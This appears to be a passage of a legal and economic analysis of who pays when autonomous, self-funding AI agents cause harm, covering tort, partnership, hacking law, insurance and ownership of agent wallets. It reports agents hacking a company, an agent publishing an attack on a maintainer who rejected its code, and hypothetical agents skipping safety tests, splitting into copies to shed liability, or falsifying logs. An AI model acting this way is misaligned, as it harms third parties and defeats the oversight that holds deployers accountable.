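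The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have helped a company in the victim's position more. It would have eased the burden of proof in ordinary fault-based claims, for businesses as well as individuals, by letting courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. The AI Act regulates companies and provides for fines, but doesn't give an injured company a claim for damages.

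Britain is at an earlier stage. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission opened a consultation on treating software and AI systems as products. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027. The Commission expects to report late in 2027, and any legislation would come after that.

American product liability is mainly state law, and courts are deciding case by case whether it covers AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which followed the death of a 14-year-old who had used a Character.AI chatbot, a federal court in Florida let several claims proceed, including some about the product's design, without deciding whether they were right. The AI LEAD Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would settle whether product liability covers AI by classifying AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*,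 from Senator Hawley's office. Grande (2026) reports in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that a House Democrat's draft from 7 October also aims to make developers easier to sue.

### Employees, tools and electronic agents

At a Senate hearing in September 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm said that the published reports on that summer's break-ins by OpenAI's agents would read like an indictment with a confession inside if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The victim's case in variant A would likewise be easy if a human employee had skipped the test in the course of the job. The firm would be vicariously liable, and the victim would have to prove only that the employee was careless.

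Vicarious liability doesn't fit software, because it passes on a liability that a worker has already incurred by breaching a duty. An AI agent owes no duties, so there is no liability to pass on. Nor is it an "agent" in the legal sense, a person who agrees to act for another, called the principal. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it.

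Dickinson Wright reads the treatment of agents as tools as bad news for companies, since a firm cannot claim that its own tool was acting for itself. The firm does lose that excuse, but in an accident case it is often better off as the owner of a tool than as an employer. A firm always pays for its van driver's carelessness, but if the van's brakes fail, it pays only if somebody neglected them or some form of strict liability applies. If the agent is a tool, the victim must rely on negligence and product liability, both of which have gaps.

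A court could still treat the agent as if it were an employee. The deployer in variant A would then argue that the agent resembled an independent contractor, for whose torts a client is not usually liable. The agent found its own customers, bought its own tools and decided how to do the work, and the firm had given it no instructions for years. The right of control separates an employee from a contractor, and a self-funding agent can operate without anyone exercising that right. In variant B, a court that accepted the employee analogy would enter judgment against a bankrupt firm, and in variant C there is no known employer.

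Contract law is better suited to these cases, because legislatures wrote rules for automated dealing decades ago. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which programs can make a binding contract even if no human reviewed the terms. The Act calls such programs "electronic agents", a term that covers simple ordering scripts as well as AI. The federal E-SIGN Act also requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person it is supposed to bind. So if the website agent agrees to maintain a site, its customer probably has a contract with the firm in variant A. In variant C, the customer has an agreement but cannot identify the other party. These rules don't help the company that lost its records, because it has no contract in any of the variants.

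Courts have also held firms responsible for what their software tells the public. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own wrong answer about fares. Attribution was easy because the airline ran the website, used the chatbot for its own business and was there to answer the claim.

Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, argue that AI's lack of legal personhood matters less than it seems. Their paper, which Jones Walker summarises on Mondaq, distinguishes status, which is whether something is a legal person, from attribution, which is how the law assigns intent and responsibility. Attribution has never required a mind. Courts infer people's intent from their conduct, and they attribute intent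 to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay argue that a court can likewise treat what an AI system did as intentional for the purposes of a particular doctrine, then assign responsibility to the humans or firms around it rather than to the AI itself.

They propose five factors for deciding when an AI system's conduct should count as intentional:

- its autonomy and initiative, meaning the gap between what a human directed and what the system did
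- its goal persistence, or whether it kept pushing towards an objective past obstacles
- its inducement of reliance, or whether its designers meant it to earn trust or emotional attachment
- its opacity, or how far anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour
- its deployment context, including whether the setting was risky or the users vulnerable

The website agent scores highly on the first factor because nobody directed it to skip the test. Goal persistence has to be judged from the logs, where one skipped test would show little but months of quietly skipping tests to save money would look like a policy. Reliance is hard to apply because the agent's customers trusted it, but the company it harmed had never heard of it. Opacity depends on which records survive. The context was fairly ordinary, although sharing a server with strangers' data adds some risk.

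No court has adopted the factors as a test. They help a court decide whether to treat the deletion as deliberate, which a negligence claim doesn't require. Their main limitation here is that they don't help a court decide who should answer for the deletion: a deployer who left three years ago, the model provider, or a developer who wrote one part of the code. In variant A, a court could at least attribute the act to a firm, and Gervais and Nay have a good answer to any claim that the agent's autonomy rules this out. Variant C has no such firm, and their method needs an identifiable person or institution to attribute the act to.

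### Partners by accident

People who profit from an agent without running it may be liable as partners. Under California law and similar statutes in most other states, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, even if they never meant to. Each partner is personally liable for all of the partnership's debts.

*CFTC v. Ooki DAO* alarmed holders of cryptocurrency tokens. A company called bZeroX ran blockchain software that let customers make leveraged trades in cryptocurrency. In 2021 it handed control of the software to a DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, a group whose members make decisions by voting with tokens. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, the founders promoted the move as a way to put the business beyond the reach of enforcement. In September 2022 the CFTC settled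 with bZeroX and its two founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO. It described the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group that can be sued without having registered as a company, and said its members were the token holders who had voted.

Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 Judge William Orrick entered a default judgment ordering it to pay $643,542 and take down its website. The case is weaker authority than its fame suggests because no one contested the CFTC's account of who the members were. The order to pay was against the group, not each voter, but the founders' settlement treated the founders as personally liable for the DAO's violations because they were members who had voted. Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, dissented, partly because making people liable for voting discourages them from taking part in governance.

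A private lawsuit over the same software more closely resembles the hypothetical accident. A thief used a phishing email to get a developer's private key and stole about $55 million, and users sued for negligence. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a federal court in California refused to dismiss their claim that the token holders were partners. The court relied on the holders' governance rights, which included a say in how the DAO ran and potentially in how it used its treasury.

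Some AI agents already have token holders of this sort. Spore.fun's token holders can vote on changes to the agents' "DNA". If one of these agents destroyed a company's records after holders approved a change that removed its safety checks, the company could argue that the voters were running a business together and had themselves made the careless decision. This argument would matter most in variant B, since some of the voters might be solvent. In variant C, the blockchain would show which addresses had voted, but not who owned them.

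Without such a vote, the claim has two weak points. First, someone who bought a token hoping its price would rise may not be a co-owner of anything. Second, partnership only spreads existing liability among the partners, so the victim still needs a wrongful act by a partner or by someone acting for the partnership. When an agent makes every decision itself and the token carries no votes, both co-ownership and such a wrongful act are hard to find.

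A developer who merely takes a share of an agent's earnings, as in the shared-wallet arrangements that Qu and colleagues expect, cannot be the agent's partner, because partners must be legal persons and the agent is not one. A court might instead treat the developer as the sole owner of a business that runs itself. The victim would still have to prove negligence or some other basis for liability, but a developer who received regular payments from the wallet would find it much harder to claim to have abandoned the agent.

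### Hacking without a hacker

If the agent had broken into the other company's database, perhaps with a password it found online, criminal law would become relevant. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000. But it generally requires knowing or intentional conduct. Johnson explains that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. A deployer who hasn't looked at the agent since spring would not have known them. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't bring charges under the present statute for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, the AI company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

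On 1 October 2026 Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to fill this gap. The bill, as summarised in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, would bring operators under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop either.

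The provision on operators is hard to apply to an abandoned agent. Recklessness normally means that a person saw a risk and ignored it, but MeriTalk's wording requires the agent itself to be reckless. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley described the idea differently in a newspaper article before the announcement, saying users would be liable for deploying agents "in a reckless way". The newspaper version makes more sense, since courts know how to judge a person's recklessness. Under either version, a deployer who has forgotten about an agent could deny "knowingly" running it, so the bill might be toughest on operators who pay attention.

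The developer provision wouldn't have this problem, because it concerns safeguards at the design stage. Neither provision would cover the original accident, in which the agent had permission to update the site but did it badly.

The bill is not law. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen "if it passes", and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. If the bill has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it would lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

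### When nobody knows whose agent it is

An incident in February 2026 came close to variant C, though with much smaller stakes. An agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to Matplotlib, a free software library that scientists use to draw charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project wanted a human to be responsible for contributions. The agent then published a blog post attacking his character and motives.

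Shambaugh didn't know who ran the agent, so he would have had no defendant to name if he had wanted to sue for defamation. Some days later, someone contacted him anonymously, claiming to be the operator. This person called the project a social experiment and denied having ordered the post or read it in advance. The agent had its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so no one provider could see everything it did. An American court can let a claimant sue an unnamed "John Doe" and demand records from the companies that host an account, but this is slow and expensive, and it works only if those companies know who their customer is.

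In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, uses an incident like this to explain a scheme for classifying agents that he developed with Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph. The scheme compares agents with dogs and their wild relatives. It sorts them by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated", meaning how closely they are tied to a responsible person who can control them.

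| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: the agent whose code a project rejected |
| More dangerous | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent that can empty a stranger's crypto wallet |

If a pet dog bites you, you can sue its owner, but a wolf has no owner to sue. Weinstock also describes "set it and forget it" agents, which keep running after their task has lost its point, and compares them with stray dogs. The website agent in variant A is something like a stray whose owner can still be identified. In variant C it is closer to a wolf, particularly as Weinstock thinks that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous.

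The scheme usefully separates two things that a term like "rogue agent" conflates. But it treats ownership as a fact about the agent, when whether an agent counts as owned can also depend on what outsiders know. The Matplotlib agent looked like a fox until someone claimed to be its operator, and even then Shambaugh didn't learn that person's name. Weinstock accepts that if his agent creates another agent, responsibility normally still leads back to him. He worries about a future with thousands of layers of agents, in which nobody can trace cause and effect back to any person.

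Weinstock hopes that the law can encourage ownerless agents to domesticate themselves, as wolves are supposed to have done when they learned that behaving well near a village got them fed. He mentions legal personhood as one possibility, which would let an agent sue and be sued. This might influence what such agents do later, but it offers nothing to someone an agent has already harmed.

The law on real animals contains a more practical idea for strays. Under section 6 of England's Animals Act 1971, a person who stops owning or possessing an animal generally remains its keeper, with a keeper's liabilities, until somebody else becomes its keeper. An owner therefore can't escape liability by letting a dangerous dog loose. No comparable rule exists for software. If one did, the firm in variant A would remain the agent's keeper however long it had gone without checking on it, and the victim wouldn't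 need to show that a monthly inspection would have prevented the accident. In variant C, someone would still have to find out who the last keeper was.

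## When the agent cannot pay for the harm it does

Even if a rule held an agent's last keeper liable, the victim in variant B would be left with a bankrupt defendant and a wallet holding $30,000. The shortfall also weakens the incentive for care that liability creates, because an agent that can lose only $30,000 has no more reason to avoid a $500,000 accident than a $30,000 one.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) analysed how people and firms behave when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. In his model, they compare the cost of taking care with the resulting fall in the damages they expect to pay. They can't pay more than they own, so the less they own, the less they gain from taking care.

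### Why a small wallet discourages testing

For the website agent, care means testing each update before installing it. Suppose the agent causes at most one accident a year, and an accident always does $500,000 of harm. Without tests, the chance of an accident is 10 percent a year. Testing costs $5,000 a year, or about seven tests a day at $2 each, and cuts that chance to 2 percent.

Testing therefore lowers expected harm from $50,000 a year to $10,000, a gain of $40,000 for $5,000. But the agent can lose only its $30,000 in an accident, so testing lowers its expected payments from $3,000 a year to $600. The tests cost more than twice the $2,400 this saves, so an agent that maximizes its own money will skip them.

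Let w be the assets a court can reach, h the harm, p₀ and p₁ the probabilities of an accident without and with care, and c the cost of care. Care pays for the agent when

(p₀ − p₁) × min(w, h) ≥ c

where min(w, h) is the smaller of the two amounts. Here 0.08 × w has to reach $5,000, which happens when w is $62,500. In Shavell's own version, where care can take any level, an injurer with very few assets takes none at all, and care then rises with wealth.

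These figures assume strict liability. Under a negligence rule, an agent that tested every update would owe nothing even if an accident happened. Testing would therefore save it the whole expected payment, 0.10 × w, and would be worthwhile once its wallet reached $50,000. Shavell finds the same pattern in general, but *On the Judgment Proof Problem* argues that strict liability gives the stronger incentive when care costs money, as an agent's does. A court cannot take money already spent on tests, which makes them effectively cheaper under strict liability. In this example, that lowers the strict-liability threshold only slightly, to $61,250, which is still above $50,000. A $30,000 wallet is too small under either rule.

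### Whether the agent should operate at all

Besides how much care the agent takes, it matters whether the agent should operate at all. Its surplus of $30 a day comes to $10,950 a year before it pays for the tests. Even with the tests, its work costs society $15,000 a year: $5,000 for the tests and $10,000 in remaining expected harm. On these numbers, the agent should close down.

With $62,500 at stake, the agent would carry on. It would pay $5,000 for tests and expect to lose 2 percent of the stake, or $1,250, leaving a profit of $4,700. These costs exceed the surplus only when the stake passes $297,500.

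| Amount at stake | What testing saves the agent per year | What the agent does under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $80 | Operates without tests |
| $30,000 | $2,400 | Operates without tests |
| $62,500 | $5,000 | Testing starts to pay |
| $297,500 | $23,800 | Closing down starts to pay |
| $500,000 | $40,000 | Closes down |

Under a negligence rule, no stake would be large enough to close the gap, because a careful agent never pays for the harm that remains. But getting the agent to test removes most of the net harm, cutting it from $39,050 a year to $4,050.

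The case for shutting the agent down assumes that its revenue equals its value to society. If customers would have paid another $12 a day for the same service, the careful agent's work is worth slightly more than it costs. The model also assumes that victims can't protect themselves, but the company that lost its records could have kept a backup elsewhere.

A larger assumption is that courts always identify the agent responsible and reach its money. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who can't pay from those who are never caught, which earlier writers had treated as the same case. The website agent may be both unable to pay and never caught. If victims could enforce their claims only half the time, testing would not be worth its cost until $125,000 was at stake. And since a court can't order software to pay, the calculation holds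 only if there is some legal way to reach the wallet, such as a claim against the owner of the coins.

Finally, the model is based on the assumption that the agent is risk-neutral, treating a 10 percent chance of losing $30,000 as a loss of $3,000, and looks one year ahead. A language model may do neither. Looking further ahead could make the agent more careful, because an accident that put it out of business for good would also end its future income. Adding $32,500 of that income to the money in its wallet would be enough to make testing worthwhile. That is three years' surplus at the present rate, or about five and a half years' if the agent pays for tests every year. But looking further ahead would not make the agent more careful if it could start again with a new key and a new server.

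### An agent with nothing left to lose

Suppose the agent's reserve has fallen to $900, enough to cover ten days' running costs. Testing would now save it $72 a year in expected damages, but if the agent otherwise just breaks even, spending $13.70 a day on tests will exhaust the reserve in 66 days. If it skips the tests, the chance of an accident in that time is about 2 percent. An agent that aims to keep running will take that chance, because a court can only take money that the tests would have used up anyway.

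Dangerous work becomes attractive for the same reason. A job might pay $3,000 and carry a 10 percent risk of destroying $500,000 of somebody's data. If the agent took it, it would have a 90 percent chance of ending up with $3,900 and a 10 percent chance of ending up with nothing. Its expected gain would be about $2,600, while the expected loss to others would be $50,000.

A developer can also keep an agent poor by design. Under the dual-wallet arrangement, a developer who collected everything above $5,000 would receive a steady income while the agent never held more than $5,000 for claimants to recover. Firms in conventional industries do something similar when they sell assets that are about to become liabilities. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman find in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American oil and gas companies are especially likely to transfer low-revenue wells to firms with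 lower revenue, and that transferred wells are less likely to be plugged at the end of their lives. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*.

Copying has the same effect. Suppose the agent splits into four copies, as in variant C, each with $7,500 and a quarter of the work. Each copy would pay $1,250 a year for tests that cut its probability of an accident from 2.5 percent to 0.5 percent, which would save it $150 on average. It would recover 12 cents of every dollar it spent on care, compared with 48 cents for the single agent, even though the total work and money are unchanged.

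### Minimum capital and bonds

If an agent has too little money at stake, the law could set a minimum capital rule that forbids it to operate with less than, say, $62,500. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such rules work mainly by keeping out the poorest operators, who take the least care and have the least reason to ask whether they should be operating.

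Shavell shows that some minimum asset requirement is worth having if the average gain from the activity is less than the expected harm when nobody takes care. Agents like this one easily meet that condition, since they gain $10,950 and threaten $50,000 in harm. But the best minimum is always lower than the full harm, because a high one also excludes people whose work is worthwhile. His 1986 paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but has expected losses of only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would shut out an operator who could comfortably cover the expected losses.

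Capital also has a more practical weakness for a self-funding agent, which can show an inspector $62,500 on Monday and send it to another address on Tuesday. A bond prevents this because a third party holds the money, returning it if the agent shuts down without unpaid claims and otherwise paying it to the victim. The bond should be $62,500 if a court can reach nothing else, or $32,500 if the victim can also reliably take the $30,000 wallet. This bond is security for damages, unlike a deposit that a platform might take to enforce its own rules, so someone has to decide that the agent caused the harm before the victim is paid.

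The bond corrects the agent's decision about testing, but the agent still operates when it should close. The $62,500 bond would also cover only one-eighth of a $500,000 loss to victims. If four copies split the work equally, each would need its own bond. Each copy would carry a quarter of the risk but also pay a quarter of the testing costs, so it would still need $62,500 at stake, or $250,000 across all four. A single shared bond would work only if every copy cared about losing all of it.

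An agent saving $30 a day would take almost three years to set aside the extra $32,500, and it would operate without a full bond until then. The deployer would therefore have to pay at launch. This may be the scheme's best feature, because launch is the only time when a human is certain to be present and to want something from the agent.

Locking money away also has a cost. If the deployer could otherwise earn 10 percent a year on it, the $62,500 bond costs $6,250 a year and turns the agent's $4,700 profit into a loss of $1,550. The deployer would then shut the agent down, which happens to be the right result in this case. But the same cost would also shut down an agent whose accidents did only $100,000 of harm, even though that agent would be worth keeping if it tested its updates.

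### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can put the whole $500,000 at stake without anybody having to own $500,000. Suppose the law requires full cover and an insurer can see whether the agent tests its updates. Before the insurer's overheads and profit, the premium would be $10,000 a year with tests and $50,000 without. The agent would spend $5,000 on tests to save $40,000 in premiums. Tests and insurance together would cost $15,000, more than its $10,950 surplus, so it would close. No other remedy discussed so far gets both decisions right and pays the victim in full.

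The agent would never buy this policy voluntarily. Of every dollar in premiums, 94 cents would cover losses that it couldn't have paid anyway.

The result changes if the insurer can't observe how much care an agent takes. A fully insured agent then gains nothing by testing, so it won't test, and the insurer has to charge everyone $50,000. The website agent would close, but an agent with a surplus of $60,000 would pay the premium and run without tests, even though tests would cut expected harm by $40,000 a year. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance can make injurers less careful than they would be if they risked losing their own assets.

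Partial cover can also discourage care, a problem Shavell calls premium-related moral hazard. An agent with $65,000 and no insurance would test its updates. If it pays $4,000 for $200,000 of cover, an accident still leaves $300,000 of the harm uncovered, so the agent would lose everything it has. But it now has only $61,000, which is too little to make testing worthwhile. An insurer that foresaw this would charge $20,000, leaving the agent with even less to lose. Shavell finds that in such cases an asset requirement may be better than insurance.

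Much therefore depends on what insurers can observe. Software is in one respect easier to supervise than a driver, because a log can record every test but not how attentively someone watches the road. But an agent that controls its own server can also falsify its log. An insurer would want tests to run on a machine the agent doesn't control, or updates to be blocked until an outside service has confirmed the results.

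Oil and gas drilling provides good evidence that compulsory insurance can work. In 2001 Texas began requiring drillers to insure against damage beyond their own assets. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small firms' environmental outcomes then improved substantially and that these firms produced less. According to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, large drillers' violations of water-protection rules hardly changed, while small drillers' violations fell noticeably and those with the worst records left the market. Insurers set premiums partly on a firm's safety record. Small firms thus either operated more carefully or closed, much as the model predicts. The requirement may be harder to enforce on AI agents, because an uninsured agent could rent a server in another country, while a driller is a known firm with a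 well at a fixed location.

### What insurers offer and exclude

In 2025 and 2026 some insurers began selling cover for AI agents while others were excluding AI from ordinary policies. The change that could have the widest reach came from Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy wording for American insurers. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover under a general liability policy for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Of the other two, one applies only to personal and advertising injury and the other only to products and completed work.

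The definition in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* includes any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text or code. That clearly includes the website agent. But the exclusion might make little difference to this accident, because standard American general liability policies already exclude most losses of electronic data. It would matter more if a faulty update had overheated a machine and burned somebody.

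W. R. Berkley's exclusion is closer to this case. The exclusion, form PC 51380, removes cover for any claim arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI, according to P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, an industry newsletter. It applies to three kinds of policy, including errors and omissions insurance, which covers businesses for mistakes in their professional work. The newsletter also reports that AIG, Great American, Hamilton and Philadelphia Indemnity have filed their own exclusions with state regulators.

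A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't oblige it to. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026), a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms said he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption in most types of policy but thought some insurers would rather charge extra for the risk. An old policy that doesn't mention AI may cover it by default until the insurer adds an exclusion. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) notes that cyber or property insurance may cover business interruption involving AI, so the victim may also be able to claim on its own policies.

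Armilla, a company that writes policies on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched a dedicated AI liability policy in April 2025. In January 2026 it announced limits of up to $25 million per organisation and enhanced cover for autonomous agents (Armilla, 2026). The policy names "AI Agent Mistakes", which include incorrect decisions and failures to escalate (Armilla, *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*). Armilla's joint product with the insurer Chaucer combines AI liability limits of $25 million or more with $10 million of cyber cover. The start-up AIUC takes the approach that Shavell's model supports. It planned to set a safety standard, have auditors try to make agents misbehave, and price its cover according to the results (Fortune, 2025).

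The $500,000 loss is only 2 percent of Armilla's limit, but finding a policyholder would be difficult. Armilla sells to companies that build and deploy AI. The firm in variant A could have applied, but it would have had to renew the policy and answer questions about an agent it hadn't looked at since spring. Bankruptcy would probably end the renewals in variant B, and an anonymous deployer in variant C is unlikely to apply. AIUC's audits may also soon be out of date if an agent rewrites its own code or switches models.

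It is also uncertain how much of the advertised cover would pay out. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions. They counted a threat as covered if an insurer named it in public material, and they accept that this gives an upper limit because the contract may cover less.

Leung and colleagues regard shared dependence on a few AI models as the only really new obstacle to insurance. Insurers rely on accidents being mostly independent. An insurer that covered 1,000 careful website agents would expect about 20 accidents a year and $10 million in claims. But if all 1,000 used the same model and a fault in it made them install the same bad update, claims could reach $500 million in one night. Leung and colleagues cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who argued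 that insurers may be able to absorb one very large loss at one customer but can't readily price a mistake by an AI provider that hits many customers at once.

### Making deployers and financiers pay

The law could hold people with money liable instead of adding money to the agent. Qu and colleagues suggest keeping "residual liability" for those who materially enable an agent or benefit from it, especially where required safeguards are missing. If the solvent firm in variant A were strictly liable, it would stand to lose the full $500,000, which would give it a strong reason to test updates or shut the agent down.

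Shavell adds that extending liability reduces risk only if the new defendant has assets and can influence the injurer. A firm that has given up every copy of the key can no longer test updates, however much it stands to lose. Liability would have to influence the firm before launch, by making it hesitate to release something it couldn't later control. Qu and colleagues doubt that this would stop everyone. Launching an agent may cost very little, and some deployers will be anonymous, malicious or interested mainly in the experiment.

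Financiers are easier to influence because they want their money back. A lender that might have to pay for an accident could insist on tests before it lends. If it can't check that the tests happen, it will charge more interest, which reduces the borrower's assets just as an insurance premium does. Other studies that Shavell discusses find that potential defendants may also reduce their own capital to limit what they can lose. For these reasons, partial liability for financiers can work better than full liability.

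However, a cap would have to be fairly high. If a backer's liability were capped at the $20,000 they had received from the website agent, that sum and the money in the agent's wallet would put $50,000 at stake, less than the $62,500 needed to make testing worthwhile.

### Compensation funds

A fund can pay the victim even if nobody responsible has any money. Shavell points to the funds that some American states created for people injured in car accidents who won a judgment but couldn't collect it. In New Jersey, motor insurers contributed to the fund. A similar fund for AI agents would cover the $470,000 that the wallet could not. It could help in variant C too, but only if its rules let a victim claim without first winning a judgment against somebody.

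Paying for the fund is harder. Suppose 1,000 website agents contribute equally. If none of them tests its updates, they will cause about 100 accidents a year, and each agent's share of the shortfall will be $47,000, over four times its surplus. If they all test, the share drops to $9,400. But if only one agent starts testing, it lowers the fund's expected costs by $37,600 and its own contribution by about $38, since the saving is spread over all 1,000, so none of them would test.

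The fund could charge careless agents more, but it would then have to observe how careful each agent is, as an insurer does. Or it could collect from a broader group, such as hosts and model providers, who could afford the payments and might refuse to serve agents that didn't test. Shavell also considers requiring potential victims to insure themselves, as some states require drivers to carry uninsured motorist coverage. That would compensate the company that lost its records, but the company would have to pay premiums to cover harm done by other people's agents.

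### Punitive damages for harm too large to insure

Every remedy so far assumes that somebody can pay for the harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, considers accidents too large for any defendant or insurer to cover. In his Noema essay, *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, and the company would have no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that point. This is the judgment-proof problem that Shavell described, applied to one of the world's richest companies.

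In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making defendants pay for a catastrophe before it happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm of a kind that could have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. Suppose that for every 1,000 accidents costing $500,000 each, the same kind of failure causes one $1 billion disaster, which nobody could pay for. The court would add $1 million to the damages in each of the 1,000 cases, so the defendants would together pay the $1 billion in amounts they could afford.

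This approach depends on there being smaller accidents to punish. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability has trouble with an uninsurable risk that is unlikely to give any warning. Firms might also learn to prevent the smaller accidents without preventing the disasters. A reply in the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an online post about the proposal, accepts this danger and argues that punitive damages should depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk.

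Punitive damages would achieve nothing against the website agent itself, because an award of $1.5 million would take the same $30,000 from its wallet as an award of $500,000. They could still influence a solvent deployer or model provider, and Weil aims his proposal at AI companies. According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), he presented the framework at Harvard in February 2026 and combined it with strict liability and with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurance can't always cover a small agent's punitive damages, because some American states don't allow people to insure against them. An agent there would have to pay the extra $1 million from its own wallet.

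## Seizing an agent's money and cutting off its services

A court order to pay damages has no legal effect if it is addressed to a program rather than a person. The $30,000 in the website agent's wallet will help the victim only if a court can compel the agent's owner to hand it over, or if somebody other than the agent can move it. If neither is possible, the businesses that supply the agent may still be able to stop it by refusing to serve it, which would not compensate the victim but may prevent another accident.

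### Who owns coins that only the agent can spend

If the agent is legally a tool, the best starting point is that its deployer owns its earnings, just as the owner of a vending machine owns the coins inside even after losing the key. On this view, the firm in variant A owns the $30,000, although it may be unable to spend it. The main exception is money that the agent obtained by theft or fraud, which the victims can usually reclaim.

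If the deployer dies, the coins pass to the estate. If the deployer is an American firm that goes bankrupt, the coins become part of its bankruptcy estate, which under section 541 of the Bankruptcy Code includes the firm's property "wherever located and by whomever held". In variant B, the trustee who collects the firm's assets could therefore claim the wallet for all the creditors. If the firm owed $500,000 to the victim and $1 million to other people, and the wallet was its only asset, the victim would receive at most $10,000. In England, a dissolved company's remaining property normally passes to the Crown rather than becoming ownerless.

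In variant C the deployer is unknown but may turn up later, and the coins still have an owner unless the deployer abandoned them. Abandonment generally requires an intention to give up ownership. Ignoring an agent for three years doesn't prove that intention, but publicly destroying every copy of the key and announcing that the agent was on its own would be much stronger evidence of it.

Someone who finds lost property can generally keep it against anyone except the true owner, a rule that English lawyers trace to *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). If the property was abandoned, the finder can come to own it outright. But a finder has to take possession, which for cryptocurrency means controlling the wallet's key. Seeing the balance on the blockchain, which anyone can do, is not enough. The agent could own the coins only if the law made it a legal person.

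### Software that nobody controls

A deployer might argue that an agent beyond anyone's control isn't property, and neither is anything it holds. The nearest precedent is *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a Fifth Circuit appeal about Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. Its core is a set of smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that run automatically when someone sends them a transaction. Many users deposit equal amounts into one pool, and each later withdraws the same amount to a different address, so an observer can't easily match withdrawals to deposits.

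The developers could at first change the pool contracts, but in 2020 they permanently gave up that power over at least twenty of them in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money, and six other users sued. The sanctions statute lets the government block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. The court held that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could own them. An owner can normally exclude other people, but nobody could keep anyone out of these contracts. Even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their coins after the sanctions.

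The website agent would not escape ownership under this test. It runs on rented servers, and a host can delete it. Anyone with access can change its code, as can the agent itself in some designs. The law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* similarly notes that the court's reasoning would not seem to apply to organisations that keep some control over their networks. An agent in sealed hardware is a closer case, since nobody can read or alter it, but the machine's owner can still switch it off. The court asked whether a thing could be owned, so software doesn't stop being property merely because its owner has lost interest.

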